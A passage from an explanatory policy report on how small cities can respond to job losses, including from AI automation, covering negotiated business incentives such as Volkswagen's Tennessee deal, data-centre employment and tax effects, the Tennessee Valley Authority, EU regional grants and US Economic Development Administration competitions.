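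Requiring such an employer to maintain its total number of jobs would not protect its clerks. It could meet the condition by replacing 60 clerks with 60 software engineers, and in a small city many of the engineers might have to move in from elsewhere. Officials could also check too early to see the job losses. In the American study, firms hired skilled workers immediately but lost routine jobs later, after a delay of up to two years according to the published version (Tuzel and Zhang 2021). Officials who inspected after twelve months could therefore find a bigger payroll and most of the clerks still employed.

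## Deals to attract employers, from car plants to data centres

American states and cities negotiate with large employers one at a time, often bidding against each other for the same project, whereas European investment grants follow published rates. In *Evaluating State and Local Business Incentives* (2020), Slattery and Zidar studied 543 such American deals from 2002 to 2017. On average, a deal was worth $160 million to the firm, which promised about 1,500 jobs.

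Places that win a large employer gain jobs in its industry, but it is much less clear that the rest of the local economy benefits. Most incentives go to firms that would have come anyway. Data centres, now often proposed for small cities, need few workers once built. Their main local benefit is tax revenue, and governments often give up some of it to attract them.

### How Tennessee won Volkswagen

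When Volkswagen wanted a site for an American assembly plant, it started with 400 metropolitan areas and cut the list to 12 in seven states. A team of 25 consultants compared sites and asked for offers. In 2008 Chattanooga, Tennessee, narrowly beat Huntsville, Alabama, which had offered at least $386 million. Volkswagen promised 2,000 jobs and an investment of almost $1 billion. Slattery and Zidar list what the company got in return.

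| Incentive | Value |
|---|---|
| State tax credits for jobs and investment, over 20 years | $200 million |
| Reductions in local property tax (abatements), over 30 years | $200 million |
| Land | $81 million |
| Roads | $43 million |
| Worker training | $30 million |
| Rail improvements | $3.5 million |

Incentives for Volkswagen's Tennessee plant totalled about $558 million, or $279,000 per promised job. Over 70 per cent of this was tax that Volkswagen would not have to pay, and Tennessee would not have collected that tax if the plant had gone to Alabama. The other $158 million was a cost from the start, though the roads and workers' skills it paid for would still be useful if the plant closed.

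State officials predicted that the plant would lead to 14,000 jobs in total. By 2017, the number of jobs making vehicles and other transport equipment in Chattanooga's county had risen from about 750 to nearly 3,500, so Volkswagen seems to have kept its promise. There is less evidence of the wider gains. A simple comparison with Huntsville's county implies that the plant reduced total employment in Chattanooga's county by nearly 8,800 jobs, which is hardly believable. When only two counties are compared, other events in either one can affect the result more than the plant does.

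### Comparing winners with runners-up

With many such pairs, these accidents should mostly average out. The runner-up is a good comparison because the firm judged the two places similar. Greenstone, Hornbeck and Moretti (2010), in *Identifying Agglomeration Spillovers*, used this method to study existing factories in counties that won a large manufacturing plant. Before the new plants opened, productivity had followed similar trends in the winning and losing counties. Five years after the opening, existing factories in the winning counties were 12 per cent more productive than those in the losing counties.

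The gain was larger for factories that used similar workers and technology to the new plant, perhaps because skilled workers and ideas moved between the plants. A small city may have few factories similar enough to benefit. Greenstone, Hornbeck and Moretti (2008), an earlier version of the study, found that labour costs also rose, so the factories' profits increased by less than their productivity. Slattery and Zidar also cite a re-analysis by Patrick, which found that the estimates depended somewhat on the choice of runners-up and that a large plant increased economic activity only modestly.

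Slattery and Zidar applied the same method to subsidy deals made between 2002 and 2012. On average, winning counties gained about 1,100 more jobs in the subsidised firm's industry than the runners-up. They found no clear gain in other industries, in total employment or in the share of residents with a job. House prices fell by about 4 per cent relative to the runners-up, though that decline may have begun before the deals.

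This doesn't prove that the local multiplier is zero. The average county in the sample had 280,000 jobs, and the margin of error for total employment runs from a loss of about 2 per cent to a gain of about 3 per cent. If the 1,100 jobs had led to another 1,100 in shops and services, all 2,200 would be less than 1 per cent of the total, too few to detect.

The two studies also chose their plants differently. Greenstone and colleagues looked at places that won large investments, while Slattery and Zidar looked at places that paid large subsidies, some of them for fairly small projects. When Slattery and Zidar analysed the older sample of plants, they too found gains beyond the plant's own industry. The size of the investment may therefore matter more than the size of the incentive, and a mayor can't make a modest project large by offering a bigger subsidy.

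### How often an incentive changes the decision

Timothy Bartik, an economist at the Upjohn Institute in Michigan, reviewed 34 estimates of how often incentives change where firms locate. He concluded that between 2 and 25 per cent of the firms that receive incentives would not have chosen the same place without them, according to *Plan of Record*, a research plan from the American Institute for Economic Research. The median estimate was about 12 per cent.

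Deadweight on this scale makes each extra job far more expensive than it looks:

$\text{cost per extra job} = \frac{\text{cost per subsidised job}}{\text{share of decisions the incentive changes}}$

If a city pays $24,000 for each subsidised job, and the subsidy has a 12 per cent chance of changing the firm's decision, the city pays an average of $200,000 for each job it would not otherwise have had. Bartik estimates that a typical tax incentive costs roughly the same per extra job. With a 25 per cent chance, the cost would be $96,000, and with a 2 per cent chance, $1.2 million.

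The average share doesn't apply equally to every deal. An offer of $279,000 a job should sway more firms than one of $24,000, and Slattery found in separate work that incentives do affect where the largest plants go. Tennessee would probably have lost Volkswagen if it had offered nothing while Alabama offered $386 million. But city officials rarely know how close the contest is, and a company can name a rival site it doesn't intend to use.

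In the United States, more than 30 per cent of new establishments with over 1,000 employees get an individually negotiated subsidy, compared with fewer than 0.2 per cent of those with under 250. This is worrying because only small firms expanded in response to grants in the British study of investment grants. However, some of the large US employers may have been choosing between states, and the British study would not show whether subsidies affect that choice because its grants went to firms already in an area.

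### Why a job may be worth more in a distressed place

Bartik wants to direct incentives to hard-hit regions and to employers who promise to hire local residents. The case for this depends on who fills the jobs. Suppose an incentive brings 100 extra jobs at $200,000 each. In a booming city, perhaps 10 would go to residents who would otherwise be out of work, and the rest to newcomers or people who already had jobs. The cost would be $2 million for each resident brought into work. In a city that has just lost its main employer, 40 might go to residents who would otherwise be out of work, and the cost would be $500,000 each.

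However, distressed places also pay more for each job. Slattery and Zidar found that counties with average wages below $40,000 paid over $350,000 per promised job in the average deal, while those with average wages above $100,000 paid less than $100,000. A job in the poorer county would have to do at least three and a half times as much good for the deal to be equally good value. That is possible after a plant closure, but hard to achieve in a county that is poor and has not had one.

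The poorest places seldom win these deals. In 2000, the average winning county had 407,000 people, compared with 91,000 in the average American county, and its wages were nearly a third higher. Most of the evidence on them therefore comes from places bigger and richer than a struggling small city.

### Training and advice instead of tax breaks

States also offer help in kind. In customised training, a college or state agency trains people for jobs at one employer, whereas a sector programme prepares them for many employers in an industry. Tennessee's scheme has paid about $4,000 per new job across 874 projects since 2011. Manufacturing advice services send specialists to small and medium-sized factories to help with tasks such as reducing wasted material, meeting quality standards or finding new customers.

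In Bartik's model, such services cost about a third as much per extra job as tax incentives, according to AIER. That would be about $67,000 per job. The difference is plausible, because a small manufacturer may not know what help it needs or be able to afford a consultant, while a multinational can easily train its own staff. A tax credit spread over 20 years also does little to sway managers who care mostly about the next five. But the estimate comes from a cost-benefit model, not a trial, and public money for customised training is also wasted if the employer would have paid for the same course.

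A small city can offer firms advice without having to outcompete richer places. Advice also spreads the money across many firms instead of making the city more dependent on one. But advisers can only help factories that exist, and a town whose main plant has closed may have few left. Advisers will also sometimes recommend automation, which was associated with more hiring at the specialised Finnish manufacturers but may not be elsewhere.

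### Whether to stop the bidding

Good Jobs First, a non-profit that tracks subsidies and campaigns for more disclosure, objects that "the poor pay more". Companies prefer prosperous urban areas, so poorer places have to offer larger subsidies. The group's founder cites Slattery and Zidar's results as evidence that these places get no regional growth in return. Bidding can also leave the country as a whole worse off. If two states compete for a plant that would open in one of them anyway, the subsidy moves money from taxpayers to the company's shareholders.

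Critics also suspect that politicians offer incentives to win votes, and some evidence supports this. States increased their incentive spending per person by more than 20 per cent in half of the years when the governor ran for re-election, but in only a fifth of other cases.

Bartik agrees that most deals don't change a firm's decision, but he favours reform over abolition. He would aim incentives at new investment and jobs in industries that sell beyond the region and have high multipliers, rather than at chosen companies. This would reduce the scope for political favours. Moving a job from one place to another could also benefit the country if more people need work in the second place. That depends on governments targeting such places, and the places that win deals now are mostly better off than average.

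States would find it hard to agree on a ban on these subsidies. New York can give them up more easily than a poor state that has little else to offer. In 2019, Kansas and Missouri promised to stop paying firms to move across the state line within Kansas City, but both then rushed to finish large deals before the agreement took effect.

### How many people data centres employ

A data centre is a building full of computer servers, with the power and cooling equipment to keep them running. The AI boom has shifted construction towards rural areas, which have more land. About 87 per cent of existing American data centres are in urban areas, but 67 per cent of planned ones are in rural areas, according to *Data Center Policy in Ohio* (2026), a cost-benefit study by the Ohio consultancy Scioto Analysis.

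Counties that attract data centres were often growing quickly beforehand, so a simple comparison with other counties overstates the centres' effects. Dany Bahar and Greg Wright instead compared them with the sites of 52 projects that companies announced and then cancelled. According to Brookings' summary of their results, *New evidence on data center employment effects*, employment in data processing rose by 56 per cent over ten years in areas that got their first large data centre, compared with areas where the project was cancelled. For a typical county, the total gain was only 100 to 200 jobs. Wages didn't change, and house prices rose by 2 to 5 per cent.

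These estimates may change again. An earlier version of the study, covering about 770 facilities instead of 1,500, found a 4 to 5 per cent rise in total private employment. It is somewhat reassuring that the revised figure is close to what one would expect from the number of staff in the buildings.

Yue and Zeng (2026), in *Data centers boost jobs 4% in cities*, report much larger effects in metropolitan counties, where employment eventually rose by 4.1 per cent relative to similar counties without a data centre. In less populous counties, the effect on jobs was negligible. Georgia Tech's *The economic impact of data centers* gives the likely reason: rural centres often have fewer than 100 permanent workers and bring in many specialist services from elsewhere.

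In a county with 75,000 jobs, a 4.1 per cent gain would be about 3,000 jobs, at least 15 times Bahar and Wright's estimate. Yue and Zeng probably overstate the effect, since even a carefully chosen comparison county may lack the growth prospects that drew the data centre. The metropolitan average also combines small cities with places like Atlanta, which have far more contractors and suppliers to benefit.

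*Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* (Alvarez, Argente and colleagues, 2026) also tries to solve this problem. It predicts each county's data-centre growth by combining the growth of data centres abroad with the county's distance to long-distance fibre-optic lines and its share of the country's urban graduates in 1980. By 2020, a county whose data-centre revenue had grown roughly 2.7 times as much as another's had 3.9 per cent more employment growth. But places with many graduates in 1980 have prospered for many other reasons, and some of that success could be wrongly attributed to data centres. When Alvarez and colleagues compared only counties in the same state, the estimate fell to 2.6 per cent and could have been zero.

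### Construction jobs and OpenAI's Ohio campus

Construction employs many more people, but only for a few years. Schulz (2026), in *Data Centers Power Wisconsin Construction Boom Despite Public Backlash*, reports that construction accounted for half of Wisconsin's new non-farm jobs as companies built huge data centres there. Hicks, in *Data Centers and Local Job Creation*, compared Texas counties and found about 195 extra jobs in non-residential building for each data centre. He found no significant gain in the information industries as a whole, because growth in data processing seemed to come with losses in related work such as telecommunications.

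Developers' job forecasts usually rely on models that multiply expected spending by an assumed number of jobs per dollar, then add jobs at suppliers and local shops. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) explains that these are gross figures. Hicks points out that they count every vacancy a project creates as an extra job for the region, which assumes an unlimited supply of workers. But an electrician who goes to work on a data centre may leave a hospital project short of one.

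The largest projects can promise more jobs than the host county has residents. OpenAI plans to lease about 8 gigawatts of a campus that the energy company SB Energy wants to build around a former uranium enrichment plant in Pike County, Ohio. OpenAI says the campus will create 35,000 construction jobs over six years and 2,500 long-term ones (Forster, 2026, *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus*). The county has only about 27,000 residents. If all 35,000 workers are on site at once, nearly all of them will have to come from elsewhere. If each year of work is counted as a separate job, the average would be under 6,000 workers at a time, still a very large number for local housing and roads to absorb.

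The 2,500 permanent jobs would matter a lot in such a small county, if residents can get them. OpenAI says it and SB Energy will prioritise local workers, and that it will work with schools and unions to prepare people for the jobs. It also plans to report each year on local hiring, which should make the promise easier to check. Most small cities will get nothing on this scale. If an insurer replaced 800 clerks with AI, a typical data centre would make up for 100 to 200 of the lost jobs, and few of the clerks could move straight into work on cooling systems or electrical equipment.

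### Tax revenue and the cost of each permanent job

Data centres create far fewer jobs per dollar invested than car plants. Volkswagen invested about $500,000 for each job it promised in Chattanooga. OpenAI's planned campus in Effingham County, Georgia, would cost $20 billion and create up to 1,000 permanent jobs, or at least $20 million per job, according to Bryan County News' *OpenAI plans $20B data center in Effingham County*. County leaders are more interested in the tax revenue, which they say could let them abolish the county's property tax on residents' main homes.

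Oklahoma State University Extension's *The Economics of Data Centers* points out that how much a place receives depends on state tax rules and the deal it strikes. Suppose a $1 billion data centre with 100 workers opens in a city that taxes property at 1 per cent. It would pay $10 million a year, enough to fund a lot of retraining. If the city halves the bill to attract a company that would have come anyway, it gives up $5 million a year, or $50,000 per job.

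Some states have given data centres much larger subsidies. Brookings reports that Virginia's sales-tax exemption for them cost about $1.6 billion in the 2025 fiscal year. AIER cites a Good Jobs First calculation that Illinois's subsidy was about $1.4 million per data-centre job. That is five times what Tennessee promised Volkswagen per job.

These tax breaks may do little to attract the largest projects. Bahar and Wright found that incentives equalled about 2 per cent of construction investment in counties with data centres built by companies such as Google and Amazon for their own use. Those companies choose sites mainly for power, land and fibre-optic connections. In counties where landlords rent server space to other firms, incentives equalled 62 per cent of investment. Tax breaks may well influence where those landlords build, but rented centres bring the fewest jobs.

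Goetzel, Muro and Methkupally (2026) argue in *Turning the data center boom into long-term, local prosperity* that competition for sites with enough electricity has given local governments more bargaining power. They think places should use it to get developers to invest in the local economy as well. In Pike County, OpenAI and SB Energy have each promised $40 million for community projects. The combined $80 million is nearly $3,000 per resident, but it is a one-off sum, while the lease runs for 20 years.

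### Power and water

A large data centre can use as much electricity as 80,000 homes. Yue and Zeng estimate that local electricity prices rise by about 5 per cent after one opens, though they could measure this only where a utility serves a fairly small area. Alvarez and colleagues also found higher prices, but the effect almost disappeared when they compared counties within the same state. This could be because a grid or state regulator spreads the cost widely, so a city pays for data centres elsewhere even if it has none of its own.

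Scioto Analysis predicts that data centres will cost Ohio's electricity customers an extra $16 billion between 2027 and 2034. It estimates that under current policy, the benefits of all the state's data centres over those years, including centres already open, will be 1.04 times the costs. Pollution accounts for most of the costs. A ban on building more would leave Ohio better off, because a county gets most of its extra jobs from its first few centres, while later ones still push up electricity prices. Even the 4% overall margin looks optimistic, because Scioto credits data centres with about 96,000 new jobs in Ohio since 2013. If each of the state's 88 counties had gained 200 jobs, the top of Bahar and Wright's range for a typical county, the total would be 17,600.

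A developer can reduce these costs by paying for its own infrastructure. OpenAI says SB Energy will pay for all grid upgrades and new transmission lines for the Pike County campus. The campus will draw its first 800 megawatts mainly from the existing grid and then draw on new gas plants. SB Energy's payments should protect customers from the cost of new lines, but they don't prevent pollution from the gas. The cooling system will recirculate its water, so OpenAI expects the site to use about as much water as an office building with the same number of people. Not every data centre recirculates its water, and a revised version of the study by Alvarez and colleagues found that public water use rose where data centres expanded.

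### Janesville's empty site

A plan for a data centre on Janesville's former General Motors site has collapsed. In November 2026, about 63 per cent of voters backed a referendum that requires the city to get voter approval for any development on the site worth more than $450 million, Schulz reports. Supporters of the referendum felt that the city had been slow to respond to their concerns about the data centre. Business groups warned that the uncertainty would lead companies to build elsewhere.

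The limit would apply to a car plant as large as Volkswagen's and to most big data centres. Smaller projects don't need a vote, but the cost of cleaning up the site, about $30 million, is an obstacle for them. That is 3 per cent of the cost of a $1 billion data centre and 60 per cent of that of a $50 million factory. Without public money for the clean-up, the site may be most affordable for developers who would employ the fewest people there.

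## The Tennessee Valley Authority and later regional investment programmes

Governments can pay for things that many employers use, such as power, roads, colleges and training centres, instead of subsidising one employer at a time. The largest American example is the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), which Congress created in 1933. Factory jobs in its region kept growing faster than in similar places for decades after the federal subsidies had mostly ended. The European Union's funds for poor regions have raised economic growth, but the evidence that they raise employment is weaker.

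Recent US programmes are much smaller than the TVA, typically giving a region tens of millions of dollars. Regions have to compete for the money, which is hard for a small city with few staff.

### What the TVA built

In 1930, about 61 per cent of workers in the Tennessee Valley were in farming and fewer than 8 per cent in manufacturing. The region was among the poorest and least developed in the country, according to *Local Economic Development, Agglomeration Economies, and the Big Push* (Kline and Moretti, 2013). The TVA, a federal corporation, covered 163 counties, including nearly all of Tennessee and parts of Kentucky, Alabama and Mississippi. It built hydroelectric dams, a 650-mile shipping canal and a large road network, and spent some of its money on schools and flood control. To attract factories, it sold most of its electricity inside the region at reduced rates.

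Federal funding for the Tennessee Valley Authority came to about $20 billion between 1934 and 2000, in 2000 dollars, and nearly three-quarters of it arrived between 1940 and 1958. In the early 1950s, the subsidy was worth about $750 a year to a typical household, or 10 per cent of its income. In 1959 Congress required the power system to fund itself, and the subsidies fell sharply.

Poor regions often catch up without help, so Kline and Moretti needed to compare the Tennessee Valley with similar places that had no TVA. Members of Congress introduced bills to create more such authorities in 1937 and 1945, and observers at the time expected them to pass, but political disputes blocked them. Kline and Moretti used 828 counties in six of the proposed regions as one comparison group. They also compared the valley with the rest of the South and the rest of the country, leaving out counties next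 to the TVA that might have gained or lost from it.

In each comparison, they used 38 characteristics from before the programme, such as wages, literacy and the mix of industries, to predict how the TVA counties would have grown without it. The estimated effect is actual growth minus predicted growth. They ran the same test on 1900 to 1940, before most of the money arrived, and found no significant differences, so the prediction seems to work reasonably well. The ranges below cover the three comparison groups.

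| Effect on job growth per decade | 1940–1960 | 1960–2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Farming | +10.6 to +11.9 points | −13 to −16 points |
| Manufacturing | +9.7 to +11.9 points | +3.2 to +3.5 points |

Over the whole 60 years, factory jobs in the region grew by five to six percentage points more per decade than they would have otherwise, which compounds to roughly 40 per cent more factory jobs by 2000. Factory wages hardly changed, probably because plenty of people were willing to leave farms or move in from elsewhere. Family incomes seem to have risen anyway, because factory work paid better than farming.

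Kline and Moretti couldn't separate the effects of the dams, roads and schools. They cite a study by Kitchens that found TVA electricity contracts had little effect on manufacturing output, so cheap power may not explain much of the growth. Later federal policies, such as highway building and military spending, may have affected the valley differently from other places. However, the results were similar across three quite different comparison groups, which makes it less likely that such policies explain all of the growth.

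### Why gains from clustering may cancel out

Factories often become more productive when other factories are nearby, as they did in the counties that won a large plant. Farms don't seem to benefit from nearby farms in this way, which could explain why the farm jobs disappeared after the subsidies ended and the factory jobs didn't.

To work out whether the country as a whole gained, Kline and Moretti built a model of factory productivity in each county. In the simplified version that best fits their results, it is

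$\ln A_i = \sigma \ln\left(\frac{L_i}{R_i}\right) + \delta D_i + \eta_i$

where $A_i$ is productivity in county $i$, $L_i$ is its number of factory workers, $R_i$ is its area and $\eta_i$ covers lasting advantages such as a river. $D_i$ is 1 in TVA counties and 0 elsewhere, so $\delta$ is the direct benefit of the new infrastructure. The strength of clustering is $\sigma$, the percentage rise in productivity when the density of factory workers rises by 1 per cent.

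Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.2 everywhere, and 10,000 workers move from a region with a million factory workers to an equally productive one with 100,000. The smaller region's workforce grows by 10 per cent, so its productivity rises by about 2 per cent, which is worth as much as 2,000 extra workers. The larger region loses 1 per cent of its workers and 0.2 per cent of its productivity, which is also worth 2,000 workers. The smaller region's gain is offset by the larger region's loss, so the country gains nothing from the clustering.

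The country would benefit if clustering had a larger effect in the region that gained workers than in the regions that lost them, for example because a few more factories would take the gaining region past a tipping point. Economists have long used this idea to justify a "big push" in poor regions. Kline and Moretti found no sign of a tipping point. Their estimates suggest that the effect of clustering is about the same at different densities, so they concluded that losses elsewhere offset the TVA region's gains from clustering.

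The TVA's infrastructure made factories more productive, enough to raise national manufacturing productivity by an estimated 0.3 per cent. Kline and Moretti estimate that the programme had long-run benefits of $23.8 billion and costs of $17.3 billion, with the infrastructure accounting for the whole net gain. These figures depend on their model, because nobody can observe how the United States would have developed without the TVA.

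The model also implies that the factory jobs may not be permanent. Clustering takes time, so growth in one decade leads to further, somewhat smaller growth in the next. If new roads raise factory employment by 10 per cent and each further round of growth is half the size of the last, employment ends up about 20 per cent higher. But without a tipping point, that gain would slowly fade if the roads and dams wore out. Since 1959, local taxpayers and electricity customers have paid to maintain them.

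A small city that loses office jobs to AI probably already has electricity and paved roads, so building more of either may do much less than it did in the Tennessee Valley. Kline and Moretti warn that the programme's net benefit probably depended on conditions in the 1930s. Researchers also can't tell from county totals whether any particular displaced worker found a job.

### What EU funds did to growth and jobs

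Regions qualify for the European Union's main regional grants, known for most of their history as Objective 1, if their GDP per head is below 75 per cent of the EU average. The grants pay for things such as transport, training, research and support for businesses.

*Going NUTS* (Becker, Egger and von Ehrlich, 2010) estimated the effect of the grants by comparing regions just below and just above the cut-off. A region at 74 per cent of the average should be much like one at 76 per cent, except that the poorer one gets the money. If growth jumps at the cut-off, the grants are the likely cause. This method is called regression discontinuity, and the wage insurance study used a similar comparison at age 50.

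*Effects of EU Regional Policy* (2016), by the same three economists, covers four spending periods from 1989 to 2013. Governments did not always follow the eligibility rule, and 18 of 343 eligible cases got no grant while 49 of 810 ineligible ones got one. Allowing for these exceptions, the economists found that GDP per head grew 1.2 to 1.9 percentage points a year faster in funded regions. Over seven years, that would leave a region's GDP per head about 9 to 14 per cent higher than it would have been without funding.

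The results for jobs are less consistent. Becker and colleagues found no reliable effect on employment growth over the whole 25 years, but a positive one from 2000 to 2013. Total pay rose by about as much as employment in those years, which suggests that more people had jobs but wages didn't rise. The later data include regions in countries that joined the EU in 2004, so differences between regions may explain part of the change.

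A grant can raise output without raising employment if it pays for better machines or roads that let the same people produce more. For a city facing automation, GDP growth is therefore weak evidence that residents will find work. Some of the jobs that grants create may also be temporary. Becker and colleagues looked at all EU regional funds together and found that higher funding substantially increased construction's share of local employment.

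### Skills, government quality and the amount of money

The effect of grants varied widely between regions. Becker, Egger and von Ehrlich (2012), in *Absorptive Capacity and the Growth and Investment Effects of Regional Transfers*, tested whether grants worked better where workers had more education and residents rated their local government more highly in an EU-wide survey. They could be confident that grants raised income growth in only about 30 per cent of regions and investment in 21 per cent. These were the regions with enough skilled workers and good enough government.

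The grants did not necessarily fail in the other 70 per cent of regions, since in many of them the effect may have been too small or uncertain to detect. Good government may also go with other advantages that the study couldn't measure, although one version of the analysis removes any regional difference that stays constant over time. The result still makes sense, because a region with few engineers will struggle to use a research centre, and a corrupt council may give the building contract to a friend.

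There also seems to be a limit to how much money a region can use well. Becker, Egger and von Ehrlich (2010), in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, compared regions of 150,000 to 800,000 people that got different amounts relative to their GDP. Once annual funding exceeded about 0.4 per cent of GDP, another euro produced less than a euro of extra output. Above 1.3 per cent, more money brought no detectable growth, presumably because regions had already funded their best projects. About 36 per cent of funded regions were above the lower threshold and 18 per cent above the higher one.

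These limits are averages, and a region without a railway or sewers could probably use more. Becker and colleagues found no minimum amount below which grants were useless, which is further evidence against the big push. In a 2016 paper, however, they reported that their later work did point to a minimum, so small grants may not always be worthwhile.

For a hypothetical US city of 150,000 people with a GDP of $60,000 per head, the lower limit would be $36 million a year and the upper limit $117 million. A $20 million award spread over five years is $4 million a year, or about 0.04 per cent of GDP. Awards of this size are therefore unlikely to take an American city over either limit.

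### Three American competitions

The Economic Development Administration (EDA), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the main recent programmes. Its ordinary grants average about $1.4 million for public works and $650,000 for areas recovering from economic shocks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Economic Development Administration* (2026). It awards much larger grants to fewer places through its newer competitions.

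The Build Back Better Regional Challenge was a one-off competition under the 2021 pandemic-relief law. In September 2022, the EDA announced $1 billion for 21 coalitions, in grants of about $25 million to $65 million. An upstate New York coalition led by Binghamton University won $63.7 million to develop a battery industry. Metropolitan Binghamton has just under 250,000 people, so it is one of the few winners that count as a small city.

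The Recompete Pilot Program targets places where too few people aged 25 to 54 have jobs. For each area, the EDA calculates

$\text{gap} = \text{national employment rate} - \text{local employment rate}$

using five-year averages for that age group. A whole labour market, such as a metropolitan area, qualifies with a gap of at least 2.5 percentage points. A poorer community inside a more prosperous labour market needs a gap of at least 5 points and a median household income of no more than $75,000. The test counts residents with jobs, wherever they work, so a warehouse full of commuters would not improve the figures as it could in an Opportunity Zone.

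The EDA chose six Recompete winners from 22 finalists, for awards of $20 million to $40 million. SSTI reports that Allentown, Pennsylvania, was due to get about $20 million to tackle obstacles to work such as skills gaps and poor transport. The city has about 125,000 people, but its metropolitan area has over 800,000, so residents can reach many more employers than people in an isolated city of the same size.

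Recompete awards are small relative to the employment gaps they are meant to close. In a city with 60,000 residents aged 25 to 54, a four-point gap in the employment rate means 2,400 fewer people in work. A $20 million award comes to about $8,300 for each of them. Bartik estimates that business advice and customised training cost $67,000 per extra job. At that rate, the award would create about 300 jobs and close half a point of the gap, provided that residents filled all of them.

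The five-year average also makes Recompete slow to help after a sudden closure. If a city's rate fell from the national level to five points below it and stayed there, the average gap would be only one point after a year, and the city would not qualify until the third year. Even then, there might be no money. Congress authorised $1 billion for 2022 to 2026 but provided only $200 million, and as of August 2026 the EDA had not invited applications since the 2024 fiscal year.

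Tech Hubs, the third programme, aims to build up industries such as biotechnology and advanced energy outside the leading technology centres. Its applicants don't have to show economic distress. Congress authorised $10 billion over five years and has provided about $1 billion, according to the Economic Development Administration's *Regional Technology and Innovation Hubs (Tech Hubs)*. The EDA designated 31 hubs in 2023. Designation came with no funding, but in 2024 the EDA gave 12 of the hubs $19 million to $51 million each.

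Six more hubs won a total of $210 million in January 2025, days before the change of president. The new administration withdrew the awards in May. The U.S. Department of Commerce called the selection "rushed, opaque, and unfair" and said the money had not yet been available. Manufacturing Dive reported that Vermont's semiconductor hub lost $23 million.

In July 2026 the Economic Development Administration (EDA) announced that it intended to give six hubs a total of $169 million (*U.S. Department of Commerce Intends to Invest $169 Million in Tech Hubs*, 2026). FedScoop found that only two of them, in Maine and Missouri, were among the six hubs that had earlier lost their awards. Maine's hub is due to get $20 million to bring together the state, universities and companies to develop wood-based products and supply chains. A hub in Idaho and Wyoming is due to get $31 million to speed up the construction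 of nuclear reactors. Both could bring work to rural areas, but a region that has to win the same money twice will struggle to hire staff or persuade companies to commit.

In May 2026 the EDA launched a smaller scheme that deals directly with AI, the AI Upskill Accelerator. It will make five to eight awards of $1 million to $8 million for training that groups of employers help to design. To qualify, a region must show that its employers already use AI and need workers with AI skills to stay competitive. The training could help clerks whose employers want to keep them, but it offers less to those whose employers no longer need clerks, unless another firm in the partnership is hiring.

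### Counting trainees and measuring effects

Grant recipients usually report outputs, such as people trained, buildings finished or companies advised. Tech Hubs recipients, for example, fill in a survey twice a year. These outputs show whether a project did what it promised, but not how it affected employment or earnings. The VIDA training programme in Texas reported a large rise in participants' earnings, but its randomised trial found no effect.

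Even the counts may be unreliable. The *Economic Development* page of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, lists an October 2026 recommendation that the EDA resume checking the results that recipients report. The office had made the same point in July about the EDA's disaster grants.

Evaluators could get much better evidence by comparing the winners with finalists that just missed out, as economists have done with counties that lost bids for large factories. All 22 Recompete finalists wanted the money and had put together a serious plan. But with only six winners, one plant closure or opening could change the average a lot, and some manufacturing cities have recovered without a large programme. The Tech Hubs comparison is messier, because some hubs that lost in the 2024 round won later, and two of them won, lost and won again.

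Evaluators will also need to track results over a long period. Factory jobs in the TVA region were still growing faster than in the comparison areas decades after the programme began, but the early gains in farm jobs had disappeared, so a study that ended in 1960 would have reached the wrong conclusion about farming.

### Who writes the bid and runs the programme

To win a Recompete award, a place had to submit a plan covering several years of projects, their costs and each partner's role. If the EDA approved the plan, the place could apply for the money. A Tech Hubs bid has to include a university or college, a government body, companies, an economic development organisation and a labour or training group. Large metropolitan areas have people whose job is to assemble such coalitions, but in a small city the work may fall to a planning director who also handles zoning and the bus service.

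In *The U.S. Place Based Policy Supply Chain*, Hanson, Rodrik and Sandhu (2025) estimate that America's regional spending was about $100 billion a year before the recent increase. Federal agencies distribute much of their share through competitions and complicated rules, and they rely on local organisations to apply for the money and turn it into services. Many of these organisations are charities or partnerships with business, and some places have far stronger ones than others. Hanson and colleagues suggest that these differences may determine which places get money, so that some of the neediest miss out. They call their evidence preliminary and have not yet measured the size of the effect.

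Bidding looks worthwhile on average. A finalist that spent $150,000 on staff and consultants and had the same chance of winning as the other 21, about 27 per cent, would have an expected return of $5.5 million on a $20 million award. But most finalists get nothing, and many places never become finalists. A city that has just lost its largest taxpayer may be cutting the staff it would need to enter.

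Federal money can pay for some of this work. The EDA's planning grants can cover professional staff who help communities prepare projects and find funding, and its technical assistance grants, typically about $100,000, can pay for a feasibility study. The agency's example of a planning grant is one to a coalition working out how to respond to the sudden loss of a large employer. Recompete had separate grants that places not ready to carry out a full plan could use to hire a coordinator. The law that renewed the EDA in 2025 requires some of the agency's programmes to give priority to small, rural and under-resourced communities, according to a second Congressional Research Service report. For some small communities, the agency can also waive the usual requirement to pay part of a project's cost.

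Several cities can share staff through an economic development district, a regional planning body that the EDA helps to fund. A district can apply for a Recompete award itself, so a city of 40,000 doesn't need its own grants office. The cities then have to agree on where each project goes, and the city that lost its employer may not get the training centre.

Once a city wins a grant, someone has to hire contractors, keep accounts that will satisfy federal auditors, persuade employers to take trainees and drop projects that aren't working. A consultant can write the application and leave, but the city needs people to do this work for years. The EU results suggest that a city's ability to do this work matters, since grants clearly raised growth mainly where local government was good.

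A competition can select places that are able to use a grant well, but it may exclude places that need the money more. The EU's income rule gets money to poor regions whether or not they are good at writing bids, but many of them then show no clear benefit. Paying for permanent local staff before a competition opens could ease this trade-off, though a city may have to keep paying them through several failed bids.

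## Diversification: why some manufacturing cities recovered

Many regional grants aim to diversify a city's economy by bringing in new industries, so that it depends less on its old one. Some cities have managed it. About a third of the former manufacturing centres in six rich countries have kept up with national job growth since factory employment peaked. Centres that started with more graduates did better, and American counties with a public regional university suffered much less from the decline of manufacturing than similar counties without one.

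Most of this evidence is about advantages that cities already had, so it doesn't show that a government can diversify a city's economy on purpose. Youngstown, Ohio, has been trying to replace its steel mills since 1977, without much success. The universities and office work that helped other factory cities recover are also among the things AI affects most.

### What the specialisation index misses

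The OECD measures diversification with the Krugman index, the share of workers who would have to change industry for a region's mix of jobs to match the country's. Barreto and colleagues class 0.2 to 0.3 as moderate specialisation and anything above 0.5 as very high. A town with 400 factory jobs and 600 service jobs has an index of 0.2 if factories provide 20 per cent of the country's jobs and services provide the rest.

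The town could reach an index of zero by adding 1,000 service jobs, which would double total employment to 2,000 and make its 400 factory jobs 20 per cent of the total. It could also reach zero by losing 250 factory jobs, which would cut total employment by a quarter to 750 and leave 150 factory jobs, also 20 per cent. A lower index is therefore good news only if total employment does not fall.

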